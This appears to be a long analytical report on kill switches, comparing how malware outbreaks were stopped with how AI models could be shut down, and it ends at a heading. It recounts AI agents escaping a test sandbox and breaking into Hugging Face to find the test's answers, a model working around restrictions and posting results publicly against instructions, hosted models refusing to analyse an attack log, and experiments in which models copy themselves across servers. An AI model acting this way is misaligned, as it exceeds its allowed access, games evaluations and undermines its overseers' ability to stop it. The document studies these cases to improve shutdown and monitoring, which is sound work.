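Commands sent through a server usually stopped running copies, while a date or a check at startup often stopped only new ones. SecurityWeek's *Stuxnet Still Present in Some Organizations* (2015) reports that at least 153 machines were still running Stuxnet in 2013 and 2014, after its stop date. Six of them had software for programming industrial control systems. The security company Kleissner & Associates acquired two of the worm's control domains and used them to count these machines. It warned that a capable intelligence service could take control of the remaining infections and do considerable damage. The stop date had ended most of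 Stuxnet's spread but left a control channel that outsiders could use.

Later versions of WannaCry, Emotet and Qakbot all escaped their kill switches. Emotet and Qakbot came back because people were still making money from them, whereas WannaCry's altered copies seem to have kept spreading without anyone running them. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* (2019) reports more than 4.3 million blocked attempts to infect its customers' machines in August 2019. Microsoft's fix did not stop an already infected machine from attacking others, as Mackenzie points out, so owners also had to remove the worm.

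The reach figures are not comparable. PlugX's removal command reached 5,539 addresses, about 0.2 per cent of those seen over six months. But the six-month total, like Emotet's, probably overstates the number of infected machines. We can still work out how much reach a stop signal needs.

### How much reach is enough

Suppose each copy of a worm infects R other machines on average, and a stop signal reaches a share c of new copies before they can spread. Each copy then leads to an average of R(1 − c) new copies that go on to spread. The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, so c must be greater than 1 − 1/R.

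If R is 1.5, the signal has to reach more than a third of the copies, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. If R is 5, it has to reach more than 80 per cent, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

Suppose 100 copies are spreading and R is 5. If the signal reaches 70 per cent of new copies, the next round has 150 active copies and the tenth has about 5,800. If it reaches 90 per cent, the following rounds have 50, 25 and so on, about 100 more in total. If it reaches 81 per cent, the outbreak still dies out, but only after producing about 1,900 more active copies. Going well beyond the 80 per cent threshold is therefore worthwhile.

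Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of people must be immune to stop a disease from spreading. *Clustering of susceptible individuals within households can drive measles outbreaks* (Kuylen, Willem and colleagues, 2020) gives an R of 12 to 18 for measles, which puts the threshold at around 95 per cent.

The formula makes several assumptions:

- Every copy is equally likely to reach any machine.
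- The copies that miss the signal are spread evenly.
- The signal reaches a copy before that copy infects anything. WannaCry's check worked this way, but an uninstall command that a machine collects later does not.
- Stopped copies stay stopped, and nobody releases a version that ignores the signal.
- R stays the same. In reality, it falls as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines.

Few measurements of R exist for real worms. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) used records of WannaCry running on 51 virtual machines cut off from the internet. The fifteen runs differed in how many scans the worm made at once and how long it waited between them. The researchers estimated the rate at which an infected machine infected others and the rate at which infected machines stopped for good. Dividing the first rate by the second gives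 R.

In the seven runs with the most infections, R was between about 1.3 and 1.6, so a signal would have needed to reach between a fifth and two fifths of the copies. In six other runs, R was below 1 and the worm would have died out without a signal. These estimates are very rough, because the margins of error are nearly as large as the rates and the worm infected only five to ten machines in each run.

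Chernikova and colleagues also found that machines infected with WannaCry paused their attacks for irregular periods. In their model, these pauses don't change R, because a copy that resumes later still infects as many machines in the end. A switch that only pauses copies, as Code Red's timetable did, therefore delays the spread without lowering the threshold.

R could be much higher on the open internet, where a copy may run for a long time before anyone removes it. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes, so each copy infected about 1.1 machines an hour while targets were plentiful. If owners cleaned each machine after two hours, R would be about 2.2 and the threshold about 55 per cent. At fourteen hours, R would be about 16 and the threshold about 94 per cent. Faster cleaning therefore reduces the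 reach a stop signal needs.

If nobody cleans the machines, there is no useful threshold, because every copy that misses the signal keeps spreading until no vulnerable machines are left. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, makes a similar objection to applying earlier threshold models to worms. Those models were designed for viruses, which need people's help to spread. Worms spread many orders of magnitude faster, but people still clean machines at about the same speed. The formula is more useful for slower outbreaks, or for signals that stop copies as soon as they arrive.

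### Why average reach can mislead

Suppose a worm with an R of 5 is spreading through ten company networks, each with 1,000 vulnerable machines. A stop signal reaches 90 per cent of copies overall, which is above the 80 per cent threshold. If the signal misses one copy in ten in every network, each copy leads to only half an active copy on average, and the outbreak soon dies out.

Now suppose the signal reaches every copy in nine of the networks and none in the tenth. Average reach is still 90 per cent, but in the tenth network each copy infects five others, so the worm will infect nearly all 1,000 machines. Something like this could happen with WannaCry, because a proxy or a blocked domain could cut a whole organisation off from the kill switch.

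Measles outbreaks show the same effect. According to *Social clustering of unvaccinated children in schools in the Netherlands*, the Netherlands has one of Europe's highest average vaccination rates but still has repeated outbreaks, because unvaccinated children are clustered in certain places and schools. Kuylen and colleagues simulated 600,000 people in Flanders and varied how much people without immunity were clustered in the same households, while keeping overall immunity about the same. More clustering made outbreaks more likely, larger and longer.

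Some machines also have far more connections than others. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied networks with a few highly connected hubs. Protecting even an unrealistically large share of machines at random did not end the spread. Protecting the best-connected machines first worked much better.

*Internet Quarantine* reached a similar result with a map of the internet from July 2001. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red and assumed that some networks would start blocking its traffic after two hours. When the customer networks in three quarters of the internet's administrative regions blocked the worm, it could still infect over 25 per cent of vulnerable machines within a day. When only the 40 largest internet providers blocked it, the worm infected less than 5 per cent, because most traffic passed through those providers.

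Even very high coverage failed to contain a faster worm. The 100 largest providers could block about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines. But a worm that scanned ten times as fast as Code Red could still infect at least 18 per cent of the machines within a day through the unblocked paths, even if the providers reacted in under a second.

### What a delay costs

While a worm is growing exponentially, a delay of t multiplies the number of infected machines by 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time. With Code Red's doubling time of 37 minutes, an hour's delay roughly triples the number. A delay of seven hours, about the time it took to halt WannaCry, would multiply it by about 2,600 if there were enough vulnerable machines.

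Slammer, the 2003 worm with no payload, initially doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, a one-minute delay multiplies infections by more than 130. The worm infected over 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total.

Slammer was unusually easy to block because its traffic was easy to recognise and used a port that few important services needed. Many network operators were blocking it within an hour. This reduced congestion but did not limit infections, because even the earliest blocks came after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues conclude that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. A stop signal that relied on a person to notice the outbreak and send it would also have come too late. A built-in limit, such as a cap on how many machines each copy may infect, could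 have worked in time, but Slammer's author would have had to include it.

A delay matters less once an outbreak is nearly over, as Code Red's was when the worm reached its built-in stop date. The worm had infected over 2,000 machines a minute at its peak, but Moore and Shannon note that owners had been restarting, patching and blocking infected machines throughout the day.

The time available also depends on whether one action can stop every copy. In the *Internet Quarantine* simulations, defenders could either block each infected machine's address or block all traffic that matched the worm's code. Assuming the whole internet took part, they had about 20 minutes to react if they blocked addresses, because they had to identify each newly infected machine separately, and about two hours if they blocked the code, because one description covered every copy. Similarly, registering WannaCry's domain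 once worked for every copy that could reach the website.

These times are for containing 95 out of 100 simulated outbreaks. A worm that happens to find several vulnerable machines early gets far ahead of the average. After four hours, a worm like Code Red had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable machines on average, and no more than 80 per cent in 95 out of 100 runs. A switch designed for the average outbreak would therefore fail regularly.

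### How far to trust twelve cases

The cases in the table are few and mostly famous. A researcher who halts a global outbreak by registering a cheap domain makes the news, and police publicise their successful operations. But malware that reaches its expiry date after infecting only a few machines may never be reported. The table therefore probably overstates the importance of outsiders and understates that of expiry dates.

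Stuxnet 0.5 could easily have gone unrecorded. McDonald and colleagues report that someone submitted it to a malware scanning service in November 2007, but researchers recognised it only after later versions had made Stuxnet famous. Symantec knows of other versions that nobody has recovered. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April the discovery of fast16, self-spreading malware from 2005 that secretly altered the results of high-precision calculations. Researchers missed fast16 for two decades, so they may never have found other malware that spread less or expired sooner.

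Malware writers who add limits also differ from those who don't. Stuxnet did less widespread damage than NotPetya mainly because its makers had a narrower target, not because of its expiry date. Comparisons of malware with and without a switch are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a switch prevents.

Comparing the same malware before and after its switch takes effect is more reliable. Hutchins made a similar comparison when he tested WannaCry with and without access to its domain. Sobig.F and Code Red can also be compared this way, because their activity dropped suddenly on the dates they were set to stop. These switches clearly limited the malware's spread.

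The finding that no switch undid the damage is also reliable, because it doesn't depend on which cases are in the table. WannaCry and PlugX are enough to prove that an outsider can use a switch before its author does, or after the author has abandoned it. Outsiders stopped five of the twelve cases, but that share is not an estimate of how often this happens. The table also can't show how often someone will release a version without the switch. That probably depends on whether anyone still has a reason to spread the malware.

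The growth rates used in the threshold formula come mainly from worms that spread widely, such as Code Red and Slammer, so a typical worm is probably slower and easier to stop. This bias doesn't affect the formula itself.

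## Shutting down AI models on their developers' servers

Many AI models run only on servers that their developer owns or rents. A customer's program sends a request to the server over the internet and receives the model's answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the weights of a model offered this way never leave the developer's servers. The developer can therefore stop the model without touching anyone else's computer.

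The closest malware equivalent to shutting down a model on its developer's servers is seizing a control server. But when police took over Emotet's servers, they still had to wait for each infected machine to connect and run the file they supplied. The developer of a hosted model can stop the copies without waiting for them to run anything, because it controls the machines they run on.

### What a developer can switch off

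The smallest step a developer can take is to block a single request. Anthropic does this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A developer can also revoke a customer's account, or the key the customer's software uses to log in. Finally, it can stop running the model for everyone, and lock away the weights so that its own staff can't restart it.

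Agents take more work to stop. The model chooses each action on the developer's servers, but the tools that carry out those actions may run elsewhere. Once the developer ends a session, the agent takes no new actions, but a program it has already started can keep running. Any account it created or password it obtained also keeps working until somebody revokes it.

These measures leave the weights intact, so the developer can start the model again later. That makes a shutdown easier to order, since the main harm from a mistaken one is that the model is unavailable for a time.

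### The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, so they could find software flaws before attackers did.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company suspended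 both models for all users.

Disabling Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models took hours at most. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived. Anthropic described the model it was recalling as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The PlugX clean-up, by comparison, took months and needed each country's agreement.

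The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed that the finding justified a recall. Lawyers questioned how far export controls apply to the use of a hosted model.

### What a coarse switch cost

The order did not apply to American users, but they lost access too because Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities. A developer can shut out a particular group only if it can tell who belongs to it.

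The government's first relaxation avoided this problem by using a list. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 named US institutions and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic could check customers against the list without knowing each employee's nationality. But about 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in the month, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), so some probably had to wait longer.

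The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* reports that Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days.

Users still had Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig told its clients. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software would have had to switch models and check that everything still worked. This was probably manageable for most, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The same order a year later could have interrupted much more work.

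The shutdown also affected defenders who were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own software. For two weeks they had to do this without the model that Anthropic considered the best at it. Officials in Europe and other allied countries told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so some of the disruption to users continued after the shutdown ended.

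The Fable 5 shutdown is good evidence that a developer can stop a hosted model quickly, but whether it made anyone safer is less clear. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. If so, attackers lost little when Fable 5 went offline. However, Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as far more serious than Anthropic did.

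Holding a model back before release disrupts users less than recalling it. On 26 June, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limited its new model GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Customers had to wait for the model, but nobody lost a model they were already using.

### July 2026: the models that nobody switched off

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some of the models escaped it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI could have stopped the models at any time, but it did not know what they were doing.

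News reports give conflicting dates for the break-in, but the two companies' own accounts are consistent. Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* covers actions from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, Universal Time, but puts the time inside Hugging Face's systems at only about two and a half days. OpenAI's August technical report records the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, a little under two and a half days before the last recovered action. The agents were therefore active from 9 July but broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The Washington Examiner's headline, *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), is wrong about this.

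Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week". That suggests Monday 13 July, the day of the last recovered action. If so, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within hours of noticing it.

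Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports instead that Hugging Face took two days to end the attack after detecting it. Both accounts could be right if the software raised an alert over the weekend and nobody acted on it until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day, which suggests a weekend alert may have gone unanswered.

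Hugging Face removed the intruder by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking stolen credentials. This protected its own systems but could not stop the models, which were running at OpenAI. Hugging Face did not know which company's models they were, so it could not ask that company to stop them, and OpenAI's tests continued for another six days.

Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse the log of more than 17,000 actions, but the hosted commercial models it tried first refused because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. They could also use it if a government order took their usual model offline, as happened to users of Mythos 5 in June.

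### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. The table draws on its technical report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and going online without permission | The leaders who handled the incident in early July did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
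| 5 July | An internal service had failed because of the agents' activity | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

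The response in early July shows that a stop can be too short. OpenAI's staff fixed the security flaws they had found and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the agents were back online by 8 July. Most owners of servers infected by Code Red similarly wasted the worm's pause.

The last alert came at 12:03 Universal Time on Sunday 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own servers. The alert arrived at about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, which may explain some of the delay.

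But the response time was a small part of the problem. About 205 hours passed between the first leak from Hugging Face and when OpenAI began stopping the tests, more than 199 of them before the alert. Even an instant shutdown on 19 July would have shortened the total by less than 3 per cent and come six days too late for Hugging Face. A shutdown switch helps only if someone detects the problem in time to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, but OpenAI already had that ability.

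OpenAI did not connect its own alert with the intrusion at Hugging Face until 20 July. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in, and both companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

Accounts of the contact between the companies also differ slightly. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates OpenAI's first inquiry to 16 July, but the technical report dates it to 17 July. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took about ten days to confirm its role to Hugging Face. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face of its role on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, and announced it publicly the next day.

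### Finding every copy

The shutdown required more than stopping the tests. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used to exchange messages. Ending the agents' sessions alone would have left those accounts available to later agents. By the end of the day, OpenAI had blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym again.

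OpenAI then shut down the research model that had done most of the hacking, along with related models. Its staff reported on 23 July that everything using this family of models had stopped and that they had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced in an update to its first public statement that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day, its staff found that another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family was still in use, and shut it down.

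The missed version handled little traffic, and the technical report does not describe any harm from it. But the incident shows that a developer can miss copies of a model even on its own servers. A developer may save many versions of a model and use them in different experiments, so it needs an up-to-date record of where each one is running. Unlike the police who dealt with Emotet, OpenAI could at least search all the relevant machines itself.

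The late discovery also made the eventual stop more disruptive. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models intended for release while it improved security. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

### An earlier pause that worked

OpenAI had more success earlier in the year with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Only a limited group of employees could use it, and the company was monitoring what it did. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff paused access to the model after seeing it work around restrictions to finish its tasks.

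In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model also posted them on a public website. Staff quickly took the post down, but others had already seen the results, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest to train a small AI model cited them. The results were harmless, but pausing the model could not make them private again.

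OpenAI used these failures to build new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions. Checking one action at a time had not been enough, because each step could look acceptable even when the result was not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but a user who wants the task finished may be too willing to let it continue.

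OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. The test was small, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior, so the result is only modest evidence. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The monitor would probably have helped in July, but OpenAI had left such safeguards off during ExploitGym to measure what the models could do without them. The earlier pause succeeded because people were watching the model closely, while the agents in the ExploitGym tests had fewer restrictions and less supervision.

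### Pausing unless the alarm is false

After the July incident, OpenAI changed its rules for the most severe alerts. Responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Previously, a test kept running until somebody decided to stop it.

On 19 July, the rule would have stopped the tests at about 12:33 if the alert had reached someone immediately. That is five hours before they actually stopped, and before the agents gained administrator access to the group of servers. The rule might have mattered more on 27 June, when staff correctly traced the activity to a test but saw no need to stop it. The alarm was not false, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough.

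The rule depends on an alert reaching someone. OpenAI has therefore extended its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes as it works. This monitoring did not cover the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour, and the next incident may look different.

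An AI agent can do a lot even in 30 minutes. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken over roughly 108 hours, an average of more than 160 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 80 more actions if staff used the full half-hour to pause them. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light, so an hour could pass before anyone paused it.

OpenAI is therefore working on a system that would end a test if the people it alerts do not respond. It is also building tools that would let staff stop every test of a particular kind at once. It says its end goal is for severe issues to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

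Responders also need to know in advance that they are allowed to stop a test. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. A post-mortem of the incident summarised by SANS, a security training organisation, recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorised in advance to shut it down.

Automatic shutdown makes most sense for internal tests, where a false alarm mainly delays researchers. A false alarm that shut down a public model could cut off hundreds of millions of people. For public models, it may be better to let software pause individual sessions or accounts and leave a complete shutdown to people.

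## AI copies running on other people's machines

A developer can shut down a hosted model because it controls every computer the model runs on. It has no such control over a copy of the weights on someone else's hardware. The developer may have published the weights or supplied them under a contract, or a thief may have taken them. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that licenses its model to another firm for private use. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but the developer cannot stop the system the firm builds.

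### Why a released model has no recall path

NotPetya's copies needed no instructions after release, and nobody could tell them to stop. A downloaded AI model also runs without contacting its developer, so it keeps working if the developer closes its own service. The developer could take the file off download sites, much as restoring M.E.Doc's update server kept NotPetya from customers who had not yet received it, but this would not affect existing copies.

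A developer could try to add a kill switch before release, but weights are only numbers, and whoever runs them chooses the software that reads them. An expiry date in that software would be about as easy to disable as the one in Code Red II, which someone pushed into the distant future by changing two bytes. Training a model to refuse harmful tasks doesn't solve the problem either, because further training can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

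Unlike NotPetya, a model does nothing until someone runs it. Most people who have downloaded one use it for ordinary purposes, and many would probably stop if the developer or a government gave them a good reason. Cloud companies could also shut down copies on the machines they rent out. But such a recall depends on cooperation, and anyone using a copy to do harm would ignore it.

Copies running on other people's machines can't be recalled, which also protects their users. When hosted models refused to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face, the company could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where no developer or government could have switched it off remotely.

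### A worm that ran on an open-weight model

The worm that Guan and colleagues built shows how malware could use a model that nobody can recall. It ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. They tested the worm in a sealed network of 33 machines, in fifteen runs of a week each. Each run began with one infected machine, and nobody guided the worm after that.

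On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 per cent) and started copies of itself on 20.4. Those copies made further copies, for an average of about five generations and a maximum of seven. Guan and colleagues say the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure appears to be the share of identified flaws that it exploited.

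Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and most of the failures happened because the model wrote faulty code. The worm still spread because other copies tried the same machine again, and once it had control, it copied itself 88 per cent of the time.

The worm also spread slowly, infecting an average of about three new machines a day over the week, whereas Code Red's infections doubled every 37 minutes. The number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off. Defenders would have had days to respond to a worm this slow, although a network of 33 machines is too small to show how fast it would spread in a larger one.

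The worm looked for whatever weakness each machine had, so fixing one flaw would not have stopped it. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws that became public after the model was trained.

The worm had no central server to switch off. Some machines ran the model for the rest, and if one of them failed, another could take over. Guan and colleagues conclude that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise the worm, because the remaining copies would continue and could reinfect machines their owners had cleaned.

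This conclusion is probably too strong. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have graphics chips. If defenders shut down every machine running the model, the other infected machines would have nothing to direct them, like a botnet that has lost its control servers. The main runs did not test this, because the researchers had too few chips and ran the model on their own shared pool. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts. So it could create new places to run the model, but the experiments don't show how well it would survive if defenders targeted those machines first.

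The test network was also unusually easy to attack because every machine had a planted flaw and there were no active defences. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect or remove, and a criminal would have no reason to leave them out.

### Models that copied themselves

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American research group, tested whether a model could copy itself in full to another computer. The model had to break into a vulnerable server, install its weights and supporting software, and get the new copy to answer requests. If it succeeded, the copy could run without the original.

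| Model | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (hosted) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) | 29 of 36 | 81% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate over all runs was about 7 per cent. The hosted models could not reach their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model. Their results show how well they can break into a server and set up a model, but not that Claude or GPT could escape from its developer.

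Copies could make further copies. In one run, the researchers gave the smaller Qwen model a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment. In July, OpenAI's staff took more than twice that long after their last alert to begin stopping the ExploitGym tests.

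A model that succeeds in one chain would not necessarily keep spreading. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent on the first server to 9 and then 6 per cent on later ones, perhaps partly because each had a different flaw. Even at the smaller model's rate of one in three, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable servers to produce more than one new copy on average. With fewer attacks, the outbreak would die out without a stop signal.

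Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have the right chips and that a model can reach and break into. In the laboratory, the researchers gave the model the address of each target, and each target had no defences, one simple flaw and stored login details that real web applications rarely expose.

The experiment tested whether models can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would choose to. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions earlier research that similarly held that the danger depends more on an agent's goals, persistence and access to tools than on its ability to copy itself. But that ability matters a great deal for shutting a model down, because a person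 could tell the model to copy itself.

### Viruses that nobody could unplug

People often argue that nobody could shut down a dangerous AI because nobody has ever managed to shut down computer viruses. They reason that a model, like a virus, is a file, and that once copies have spread to enough computers, switching off any one computer achieves little and nobody can find every copy.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on what makes systems hard to shut down, describes two difficulties: defenders have to locate every copy, and they have to act against each one while the surviving copies replace those already lost. The essay suggests that licensing and monitoring computing hardware might help, but would probably come too late once a self-copying system was loose. It also predicts that people's dependence on AI systems will become an obstacle to shutdown before any of these problems do.

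Malware is rarely removed completely. Conficker, for example, was still on nearly a million machines years after defenders took over its domains. But defenders have often ended most of the harm without complete removal. Police cut Emotet's operators off from infected machines months before removing the malware, and nearly all later copies of WannaCry were unable to encrypt anything. The remaining copies were tolerable because they could do only what their code allowed. A remaining copy of a capable AI agent could try something new, so the same number of copies might be a bigger problem.

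Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports sceptics' reply that the agents in recent incidents were pursuing goals that people had set. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, blamed "extremely lax" security in the test environments. Better security would make an escape less likely, but it would not help anyone find copies that had already spread, whoever had set their goals.

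### How much difference size makes

The main objection to comparing AI models to viruses is that models are far larger. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes an outside expert, O'Reilly, on the Palisade experiment. He said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain".

A model's file size is roughly its number of parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, though the 4-bit version usually loses some quality. The table shows how long files of various sizes would take to send if the connection ran at full speed. The 119-gigabyte file is the larger Qwen model from the Palisade experiment, and the others are illustrations.

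| File | Size | At 20 megabits per second (a slow home upload) | At 1 gigabit per second (a fast office network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 4 megabytes | 2 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 1.5 gigabytes | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 13.5 gigabytes | 1.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| Larger Qwen model | 119 gigabytes | 13 hours | 16 minutes |
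| 1 trillion parameters, 8 bits each | 1,000 gigabytes | 4.6 days | 2.2 hours |

The larger Qwen model is about 30,000 times the size of the virus. It would spread very slowly from a home connection. On a fast network, sending it takes less time than Code Red took to double, so transfer time alone would not rule out an outbreak at that speed, though it would prevent anything like Slammer, which doubled every 8.5 seconds.

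O'Reilly is right that a transfer of 100 gigabytes would stand out in many offices, but it would be less noticeable in a data centre that works with AI, where Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine. Those data centres also have the hardware that a stolen or self-copied model would need. Each copy in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure from the security company Mandiant cited by Air and colleagues.

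Memory is a bigger obstacle than transfer time. A virus runs on almost any computer, but a model needs enough memory to hold its weights, preferably on a graphics chip to run at a useful speed. The larger Qwen model needed two 80-gigabyte chips, and the smaller one needed one. Few servers on the internet have such chips. They are cheap to rent, at $1 to $2 an hour for the smaller model, but a cloud company can switch off a rented machine once it knows what the machine is doing.

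The worm that Guan and colleagues built partly avoided the problem, because most infected machines did not need to hold the model. But this made the worm more dependent on the few machines that did. A defender could look for those first, and they are easier to find than machines with a virus because running a model keeps a graphics chip busy.

Smaller models weaken the size objection. Qwen3.6-27B did at least as well in the Palisade experiment as a model with more than four times as many parameters, though each model had fewer than fifty runs, so Qwen's apparent lead could be due to chance. Air and colleagues say models of Qwen's size can already run on high-end consumer graphics cards.

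Experiments in Anthropic's October report showed that capable small models can run on much cheaper hardware, such as inexpensive TV boxes, according to *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026). *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms* (Ahmed, 2026) adds that small models could set themselves up to run on different kinds of hardware. Anthropic's warning was about what such models may soon be able to do, and running on a TV box is much easier than breaking into another one. But if small models learn to break into these devices, defenders could no longer rely on a shortage of suitable machines to limit their spread.

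Size will probably continue to limit where the largest models can run. At any given time, defenders are therefore more likely to face many copies of a weaker model, or a few copies of a stronger one, than many copies of the strongest. The few strong copies would be easier to shut down because they can run in fewer places.

### Stopping copies after they have spread

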